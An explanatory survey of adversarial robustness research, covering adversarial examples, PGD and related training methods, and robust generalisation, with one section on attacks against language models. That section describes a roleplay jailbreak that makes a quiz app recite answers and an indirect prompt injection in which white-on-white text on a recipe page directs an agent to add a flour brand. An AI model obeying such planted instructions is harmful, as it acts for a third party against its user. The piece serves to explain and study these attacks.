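# Adversarially robust deep learning: what has improved, from image classifiers to language agents

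## What does it mean for a model to be adversarially robust?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Many researchers also use the term for unintended changes that training did not prepare the model for, such as snow on a road sign or images from a hospital with different equipment. Research began with programs that classify email and images. Much of the newer work concerns language models, which attackers manipulate with text.

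The simplest setting is a classifier, a model that takes an input and assigns it one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. A deep neural network passes those numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce a score for each label, then assigns the label with the highest score. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, or weights.

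Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average of a loss function over a large set of labelled examples. The loss measures how wrong an output is, and it is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Models trained this way do very well on the usual measure, clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test inputs they classify correctly. But the average loss gives almost no weight to inputs that almost never occur naturally, and an attacker can construct such inputs deliberately.

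### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to theoretical work from 1988 and two papers from 2004 on fooling spam filters. The field changed when researchers discovered that the best image classifiers had the same weakness. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" for inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong.

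Their method starts from a correctly classified image and a wrong label chosen by the attacker, then looks for the smallest pixel change that makes the network output that label. Finding the true minimum is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser that balances the size of the change against the loss on the wrong label. It succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified a set of varied photographs as "ostrich" after each was altered so little that the two versions were hard to tell apart.

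Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

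The examples also carried over from one network to another, a property known as transfer. When Szegedy and colleagues built adversarial digits against one small network and fed them to a second, the second misclassified 20.3% of them, although it made no errors under larger random noise. An attacker who cannot inspect a model can therefore build a substitute, create adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original.

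### Why many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The first guess had been that their complexity made them vulnerable. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to show why a linear model is vulnerable.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose that the attacker may move each input value by at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Moving the value xᵢ by an amount δᵢ shifts the score by wᵢδᵢ, which is at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by moving the value up by ε where the weight is positive and down by ε where it is negative. Over the whole input, the score rises by

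$$\epsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|).$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the usual budget on that dataset. No colour value can then move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for any single change to be visible. Each value adds only about 0.0003 to the shift, but together they add 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

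A shift of 0.96 is enough to change the model's answer. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62% for the first class. Lowering the score by 0.96 reduces that probability to 39%, which flips the label. If the attacker had instead moved each value up or down by a coin toss, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the typical shift would have been about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so the gap between random noise and an attack is wide for images, which have many inputs.

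Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed the effect on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range. Changes of that size are quite visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

For a deep network, the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input value would increase the loss. The method moves every value by ε in that direction, in a single step. With ε set to 0.1, a network trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The method treats the network as if it were linear, so it should not work this well unless the network is roughly linear around its inputs. This is good evidence that linearity is enough to cause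 the problem, but it doesn't show that linearity is the only cause. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label but don't match anything in human perception.

On the linear account, robust deep networks are still possible in principle. A deep network with enough units can hold its output steady around each training example and still give different examples different labels, which a linear model cannot do. The difficulty is that ordinary training does not favor such networks.

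### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field its standard statement of what training should aim for instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, which the defender chooses.
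- x is an input and y its correct label. D is the distribution that supplies such pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over them.
- δ (delta) is the change that the attacker adds to the input.
- Δ (capital delta) is the set of permitted changes, for example all those that move no colour value by more than 8/255.
- L is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the changed input.

The inner part of the formula describes the attack: for each input, the attacker picks the permitted change that maximizes the loss. The outer part describes training, in which the defender picks parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Adversarial training tackles both problems together by training a model on attacks made against its current version. The mathematics predates deep learning, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

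The objective is attractive because it covers all permitted changes, including those made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the inner maximum is small for some input, the loss on that input stays small under every change within Δ. For a linear classifier, one can check robustness exactly. The worst change lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the classifier withstands every permitted change if its margin on that input is larger than this amount.

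Deep networks have no formula for the worst-case input, so an attack algorithm searches for an input with high loss and may miss the one with the highest. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, is therefore an optimistic figure, which a better attack can lower but not raise. Random testing would be far worse at finding failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, which a million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of exposing.

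### Pixels, data distributions and text

In the min-max form, δ doesn't have to be a small change to pixels. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Pennsylvania, applies worst-case thinking to three kinds of change in its three parts.

The first part keeps the pixel setting, and the second covers changes in where the data come from. One step toward handling such changes is to replace x + δ with G(x, δ), where G is a model that renders natural variation. For example, G might turn a photograph of a sunny street into one of the same street in snow, with δ setting the amount of snow. This change far exceeds any small pixel budget, but the correct label stays the same.

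A further step lets whole data sources vary. In one medical dataset the images of cells come from different hospitals, and a classifier should work at hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. Robey calls each source a domain and seeks a predictor f that does well on the worst of them:

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{e\in E}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X^e),\, Y^e)\right]$$

Here e is a domain, E is the set of all domains, and Xᵉ and Yᵉ are the inputs and labels in domain e. The maximum is now outside the average because the worst case is one bad hospital rather than a separate bad change for each image. This version is also harder in that the defender may have no data from the worst domain, whereas with pixels the defender can generate any permitted change during training. Any solution therefore has to assume something about how domains differ.

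The third part concerns text, where the analogy is looser. The attacker looks for a prompt P that makes a language model produce a response R that a judge, which may be a person or another model, labels objectionable. This corresponds only to the inner maximisation, with a yes-or-no outcome instead of a loss. Robey does not pose the full min-max problem for language models, and considers retraining them against attacks too expensive. Text also has no natural counterpart to ε. An attacker who writes a prompt from scratch has no original to stay close to, and the same request can be worded in two ways that share no words.

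### What the attacker may change, know and try

Calling a model "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, and what they are allowed to change. Some attackers want any error, others want a particular wrong label, and a malware author only wants the filter to classify a malicious program as benign.

Limiting attacks to small pixel changes is convenient, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though withstanding tiny changes does not show that it would withstand realistic ones. Evidence about real attackers supports this caution. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers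 found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker has some level of access in between. Researchers usually test under white-box access because it allows the strongest attacks. They can do so because models and defences are routinely published openly, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). Outsiders who test a commercial language model seldom have white-box access. But secrecy protects such a model less than it seems to because, as NIST notes, attacks developed on openly available models can transfer to closed ones.

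Apart from how much access an attacker has, it matters whether the attack adapts to the defence. A static attack is written in advance, without reference to the defence it meets, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. A defence can defeat a particular attack and leave the weakness in place. Some early defences, for example, distorted a network's gradients. This stopped attacks that followed the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed, and attackers found them by querying the model for labels or by using a different loss. Carlini and colleagues conclude that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility". A later project cited by NIST supports this conclusion. It designed adaptive attacks against published defences and bypassed 13 of them.

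For language models, researchers mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. ASR@k is the same measure when the attacker gets k attempts per case. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates are not comparable when the threat models or the attackers' goals differ. A model that never answers has an ASR of zero, so a test of a defence should also report utility, which is how well the model still does its legitimate task.

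### Language agents, jailbreaks and injected instructions

A language agent is a language model that reads outside content and takes actions by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. At each step, the model outputs a command, and software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Web pages and emails therefore enter the same stream of text as the user's request. NIST identifies this lack of separate channels for instructions and data as the root of many attacks. Databases have had a similar flaw for decades, in which text typed into a form can run as a command.

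Two kinds of attack on language models are easy to confuse. In the first, a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt that gets the model to produce what it was trained to refuse. For example, a developer might train the model in a quiz app never to give away answers. A player could then ask it to act out a scene in which a quizmaster rehearses by reading the answer sheet aloud, and the model would recite the answers.

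In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in content that the user's agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to turn a recipe on a website into a shopping list. The site's owner has hidden an instruction on the page, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to add a certain brand of flour. The agent adds the flour to the list, and the user doesn't know why.

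A jailbreaker needs access to the model, while an injector only needs to control a page, document or message that the model will process. A jailbreak produces output that the developer wanted to prevent for all users. An injection can instead cause an acceptable action, such as adding flour to a shopping list, which is wrong here only because the request came from the website and not from the user. A model trained very well to refuse harmful requests could therefore still follow an injected instruction. The terminology is confusing because NIST also uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where users themselves override a developer's instructions.

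Indirect injection fits the worst-case form quite well, in some ways better than jailbreaks do. The user's task takes the place of x, and the planted text takes the place of δ. The main limit on the attacker is where they can write, and this limit is loose for an agent that browses the open web.

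## How does adversarial training work, and which changes to it have helped?

In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two parts of the min-max objective, running one attack and then one model update for each small batch of training images. This makes classifiers far more robust, but the standard version takes about ten times as long as ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. Most later work tries to shorten training, preserve more clean accuracy, or increase robustness without adding training time or lowering accuracy further.

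### Training with projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for their version of adversarial training. It repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\Delta}\left[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right)\right]$$

Here η (eta) is the step size and ∇ stands for the gradient. The symbol Π is the projection, which brings δ back into the permitted set Δ if a step has taken it outside. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss instead of descending it.) On CIFAR-10, researchers often use a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. One round of training then goes as follows:

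1. Start from a training image, with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient for every colour value.
3. Move each colour value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Compute the loss on the changed images and update the model's parameters to lower it.

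Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255. Four upward steps of 2 take it to 108, a fifth takes it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108, the highest value allowed. Other values may change direction partway through, because the gradient changes as the image changes. The single-step method misses these changes because it uses only the gradient at the starting point.

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack plus the update takes eleven pairs of passes, compared with one pair in ordinary training. Robey timed several methods for training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack. The table includes TRADES and DALE, two methods explained below.

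| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0 | 0.01 | 28 |
| Single-step | 72.6 | 40.7 | 53 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 | 422 |
| DALE, cap 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 | 421 |
| DALE, cap 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 | 423 |
| DALE, cap 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 | 421 |

The jump from almost nothing to 48.1% is much larger than any later gain in the table. Adding attack steps during training soon stops helping. Robust accuracy was 23.7% when Robey trained with one PGD step, 47.9% with five and 48.3% with twenty.

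### Weighing clean accuracy against robustness

PGD training uses only attacked images, so nothing in its loss directly rewards accuracy on clean ones. TRADES, a method from 2019, has a separate term for each aim. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, write its loss as

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second term, p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels for the clean image x, and the KL divergence measures how much the list for the attacked image differs from it. The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. The attack now searches for the δ that maximizes this divergence.

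The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the loss penalizes differences between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked one. The first term is then 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With λ at 1, the total loss is 0.33, and about two thirds of it comes from the divergence. With λ at 5, the total is 1.24 and over nine tenths comes from the divergence, so training mostly reduces the difference between the two outputs. The divergence term doesn't use the correct label, so it can be low even when the model is wrong on both images.

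A low weight favours clean accuracy. In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), TRADES with a weight of 1 reached 87.88% clean accuracy, against 84.32% for PGD training. But its robust accuracy was lower, at 40.32% against 44.37%, under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that usually finds more failures than PGD. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, TRADES scored 48.99% under AutoAttack, against 46.34% for PGD training, and lost only half a point of clean accuracy. TRADES can therefore add a few points of robustness if the weight is right, but it mainly lets the developer choose the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

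Zhang and colleagues also combined the attack from TRADES with the training loss from PGD. This reached 87.55% clean accuracy and 44.77% robust accuracy, which is 3.7 points higher on clean images and 1.6 points lower under attack than PGD training. The balance between clean and robust accuracy therefore depends in large part on how the attack generates the training examples.

### A cap on the clean loss

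A fixed λ is awkward to choose because its value has no direct meaning and the best choice varies from task to task. Robey's method DALE (dual adversarial learning) instead looks for the most robust model among those whose average clean loss stays below a cap c:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] \le c$$

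Gradient methods cannot easily enforce such a constraint directly, so DALE uses duality to turn it into a penalty, ν(clean loss − c), whose weight ν changes during training. While the clean loss is above the cap c, ν grows and training shifts towards clean accuracy. Once the loss is below the cap, ν shrinks and training focuses on the attacks. This conversion is only approximate for neural networks, but Robey proves a bound on the error, assuming among other things that the family of models is rich enough.

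DALE also changes the attack. Robey proves that the attacker's search for one worst change is equivalent to a search for the worst probability distribution over changes. The exact form of that distribution contains constants that nobody knows in advance, so DALE uses a simpler one, in which the probability of a change is proportional to the loss it causes. To draw from it, DALE uses Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step:

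$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\Delta}\left[\delta + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta}\log L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\right)\right]$$

This update is PGD with added noise ξ (xi), and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. At a temperature of zero it is exactly the PGD update, because taking the logarithm changes the size of the gradient but not its sign.

The cap works as intended. As the table shows, raising it from 0.5 to 1.1 lowered clean accuracy by about four points and increased robust accuracy by three. With the cap at 0.8, DALE beat PGD training by 1.2 points on clean accuracy and 2.0 points on robust accuracy.

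These margins are small, and some of the gain may be chance, because the thesis reports clean accuracy for the same cap of 0.8 as 85.0% in one table and 83.8% in another. Robey credits the results to the changing weight, but one run with ν fixed at 0.1 reached 86.4% clean and 49.5% robust accuracy, both higher than DALE with a cap of 0.5. The comparison also relied on single-step and PGD attacks, which tend to overstate robustness. DALE probably improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy a little and may add two or three points of robustness, but it takes about one and a half times as much compute as PGD training.

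### Tolerating a small share of harmful changes

Robey's probabilistically robust learning relaxes the demand itself. An image counts as a failure only if more than a fraction ρ (rho) of random changes within the budget lead to an error:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\Pr_{\delta}\left[f_{\theta}(x+\delta)\neq y\right] > \rho\big\}\Big]$$

Here f is the model's predicted label, and **1** equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. When ρ is 0.01, the model may fail on up to 1% of random changes.

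The argument for this standard is that adversarial examples fill only a tiny part of the permitted region, and that requiring correct answers there greatly reduces clean accuracy. Robey proves a version of this for a linear classifier on a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes. For any ρ above zero, the best achievable error under the relaxed standard exceeds the best clean error by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, but at ρ = 0 the gap does not shrink. This fits the earlier arithmetic for linear classifiers, where random changes mostly cancelled out and adversarially chosen ones added up.

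Counting failures gives no useful gradient, so the algorithm borrows a measure from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of changes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(0,\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \alpha)\big]\right)$$

For each image, the algorithm draws several random changes and adjusts the cutoff α until about a fraction ρ of the losses lie above it. It then updates the model to reduce the losses above α, without searching for a worst case.

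On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 93.82%, almost as high as ordinary training. It met the standard with ρ = 0.01 on 88.55% of test images, compared with 79.17% for ordinary training and 82.90% for the best adversarially trained model. But its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%. An attacker will search for the one change in a hundred that causes an error instead of picking changes at random.

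For random changes, Zhang and colleagues instead concluded that adversarial training provides probabilistic robustness "for free". By the same standard, they measured 98.01% for PGD training and 92.56% for CVaR training. They also suspect an inconsistency in Robey's code, which included images that the model misclassified before any change. Their own figures exclude such images.

Most of the disagreement comes from this choice. Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' figures by each model's clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and keeps correct under 99% of random changes. That share is about 82% for PGD training, 83% for CVaR training and 85% for ordinary training. Adding uniform random noise to the training images does best, at 89%. Adversarial training makes a model's correct answers more stable under random changes, but the model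 classifies fewer images correctly.

CVaR training took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training. In the same tests it kept 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 0% under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. So it shifts the balance towards clean accuracy and suits settings where the changes are random noise, but it does not improve robustness to an attacker who chooses them.

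### Separate goals for attacker and defender

Training cannot directly minimize a classifier's error, because the error on each image is either zero or one and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Researchers instead minimize a surrogate, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This is sound for the defender because the surrogate, suitably scaled, is never lower than the error, so lowering it far enough must also lower the error.

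The same reasoning fails for the attacker, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. Robey gives an example with ten classes. One change to the input leaves the correct label with a probability of 11% and each of the other nine with just under 10%. The model is very unsure but still right, and its loss is 2.21. Another change gives the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%. The model is then wrong, but its loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will pick the first change and miss the second, which is the adversarial example.

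BETA (best targeted attack) gives the attacker a goal that matches the error. For each wrong label j, it maximises the margin

$$M_j(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta),$$

where f now stands for the model's scores before they become probabilities. A positive margin means that label j has overtaken the correct label y. The attack runs once for every wrong label and keeps the change with the largest margin. If even the true maximum is not positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. In training, the defender still minimises cross-entropy on the change that BETA finds. Game theorists would call this a non-zero-sum game, because the attacker and the defender no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions. The search itself still follows gradients and can still miss the maximum, so BETA corrects the goal but does not guarantee the result.

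The flaw in the surrogate has a measurable effect. A PGD-trained model kept 45.91% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, but only 43.64% under 10 steps of BETA. On nine highly robust public models, accuracy under BETA was within 0.17 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, and BETA ran about five times faster. However, APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets each wrong label, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine.

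BETA made less difference as a training method. Robey compared models under APGD, a refined form of PGD. With ten attack steps, BETA training had the same robust accuracy as PGD training, about 44.3%, and its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. With twenty steps, it gained a point of robust accuracy and lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy. It also kept its robustness until the end of training, while PGD training lost almost two points in the later stages, an effect known as robust overfitting. BETA runs one attack per class, so the attack takes about ten times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and would take far more on a dataset with a thousand classes.

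### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with a single attack step is the most direct way to save time. In Robey's timings, this took 53 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 288 for PGD training. But single-step training can fail suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In one of Robey's runs, robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD peaked at 42.64% and fell to 1.49% by the end of training. By then, the model was more accurate on images altered by the single-step attack (94.22%) than on unaltered images (75.43%).

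Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace the failure to the fixed step size. When every training attack changes an image by the same large amount, the model can learn to classify images correctly at that distance but still misclassify them after smaller changes. When they tested a collapsed model with single steps of different sizes, its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. A multi-step attack passes through these smaller distances and finds the errors there.

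Earlier remedies include starting the attack from a random point, adding more noise, and penalising models whose gradient changes too quickly near a training image. These often must be retuned for each dataset, which uses up the time that single-step training was meant to save. Teymourian and colleagues first looked for a warning signal that needed little extra compute. Training already computes a gradient before the attack step and another after it, and the two point in nearly the same direction if the loss is close to linear. In one run, the agreement between them began to drop about 50 batches before the model's accuracies under single-step and PGD attacks visibly diverged.

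SORA uses the same information to set the step size. Let g be the gradient before the step, p the list of its signs, and g′ the gradient after the step. The method keeps a running average v of the ratio p·g′/‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. For a linear loss the two gradients are equal and the ratio is exactly 1. The largest step allowed on the next batch is

$$\alpha^{*} = \min\left(2\epsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right),$$

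or simply 2ε when v is 1 or more. With the usual budget, a v of 0.9 allows the full 16/255, and a v of 0.5 allows about 10/255. The more the loss curves, the shorter the step. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and this limit. All of this costs almost nothing extra, since the gradients are already there.

The results depend strongly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SORA nearly always used the largest step, which suggests that it had little to correct. On PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, it reached a robust accuracy of 35.54% under AutoAttack, while two earlier single-step methods with settings from previous work collapsed to about 1.9%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its robust accuracy was only 1.4 points above the better of the two, although its clean accuracy was 9 points higher. Most of the gain comes from the adaptive step. Without it, robust accuracy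 on PathMNIST under ten steps of PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, whereas removing the random variation made almost no difference. Single-step training with SORA mainly changes how much computation training takes, and Teymourian and colleagues treat multi-step training as the upper bound that fast methods try to approach.

### Several attack types at once

All the training so far limited how far each colour value may move, which is called an ℓ∞ (L-infinity) budget. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of the whole change (ℓ2) or the sum of its absolute values (ℓ1), and they permit a few large changes that an ℓ∞ budget would rule out. Fog, blur and image compression are not bound by any of these limits. A model can be robust to one type of change and weak against another, and training on the second type can undo what it learned from the first.

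Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured these conflicts with 21 attacks: one for each of the three norms, 17 visible alterations such as snow and fog, and one based on a model of human perception. They took a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, trained it further on one type of attack at a time, and measured its accuracy against the others. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most of the visible alterations, but training on most of the visible alterations reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks.

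Calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS) picks one attack per batch, which takes much less computation than running all 21 attacks on every batch and averaging their losses. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. CAS gives an attack a higher score if training on it has recently reduced the loss on that attack and on others, and adds a bonus if the attack has seldom been used.

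CAS took about 2,400 seconds, against 47,000 for averaging all the attacks. On CIFAR-10 it raised the weighted average of robust accuracies from 33.51% to 51.79%, slightly above the 51.46% from full averaging. But picking attacks at random with fixed probabilities was just as fast and reached 51.41%, and the gap between that and CAS is about as large as the variation between runs. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from using one attack at a time, and the bandit method adds little robustness.

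*Generalist++* takes a different route and gives each goal its own copy of the network. One copy might train on clean images and another on ℓ∞ attacks. A shared model keeps a slowly moving average of the copies' parameters:

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_2\big)$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two copies, and γ (gamma) sets how much each copy contributes. Later in training, the copies periodically restart from the shared parameters θ_g, which keeps them from becoming too different. Only the shared model is kept after training, so running it takes no more compute than running any other network of that size. Training does take more compute, because every copy needs its own updates.

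Wang and colleagues, using one clean and one ℓ∞ copy, reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for PGD training. Their gain in clean accuracy over PGD training was larger than that of DALE or BETA. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the same method gained only about 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy.

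A version with one ℓ∞ and one ℓ2 copy kept 46.24% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 65.09% under ℓ2 attacks, compared with 44.37% and 56.99% for PGD training. *Generalist++* reports the average of the two, 55.67%, as "union" robustness. The name is misleading because a union of attacks would let the attacker try both types on each image, and an image would count as safe only if it survived both. The share of such images cannot exceed the lower figure, 46.24%. The averages for CAS also measure accuracy under a known mixture of attacks, whereas an attacker who can choose will use whichever type works best on each image.

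## Why does robustness fail to carry over to new inputs, and how far have data and scale helped?

A network can withstand almost every attack on its training images and still misclassify half of the new images that are attacked. The difference between its robust accuracy on training data and on new data is called the robust generalisation gap. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this gap for PGD training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, a gap of about 50 points. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so it failed mainly under attack. On MNIST digits, the same kind of training reached about 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap.

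### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep or improve their accuracy on new images when training continues long after they fit the training set, but adversarially trained networks often get worse with further training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on test images during training. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, dropped after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing.

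This decline is called robust overfitting. Unlike the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, it sets in gradually and also happens with multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues found it on every dataset they tried. From its peak to the end of training, robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the model that did best on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which many researchers had considered a clear improvement. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it also fell, to 49.4%. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms up to 2020 therefore came from stopping training at a good moment. The peak figures are slightly inflated because Rice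 and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop.

They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, penalties on large weights, and training images with parts masked out or pairs blended together. None of these clearly beat early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a better model, though the results varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. The occasional improvement hints that these networks had too little training data.

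### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that such a shortage can exist even in a very simple problem. Each class is a cloud of points, centred on θ for one class and on −θ for the other, with random noise of standard deviation σ added to each of the d input values. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to classify new points with at most 1% error. For a classifier that must also withstand changes of up to ε in every value, the number of examples n that it needs satisfies

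$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c',$$

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed budget, the requirement grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a cleverer method cannot get around it.

A numerical example shows where the extra demand comes from. Each input has 10,000 values. The centre of the first class is either +1 or −1 in each value, the centre of the second class has the opposite signs, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. The learner doesn't know the centres, and the simplest classifier uses one labelled example as its weights. Its score on new points from the first class averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so it almost never makes a mistake. But most of each weight is noise, and the absolute weights add up to about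 33,000. An attacker who can move every value by 0.5, a quarter of the distance between the two centres, can therefore lower the score by about 16,500 and flip nearly every answer.

Averaging 16 labelled examples reduces the noise in each weight from 4 to 1. The absolute values of the weights then add up to about 11,700. The same attack lowers the score by only 5,800, and nearly every answer stays correct. Because an attacker can make the noise in all the weights add up, the learner has to reduce that noise by averaging over more data.

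Photographs do not form bell-shaped clusters, and the number of extra examples that robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every input value is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 does not, because a small change cannot alter a rounded value. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, which probably explains why robustness was so much easier to achieve on them. In the researchers' experiments on SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

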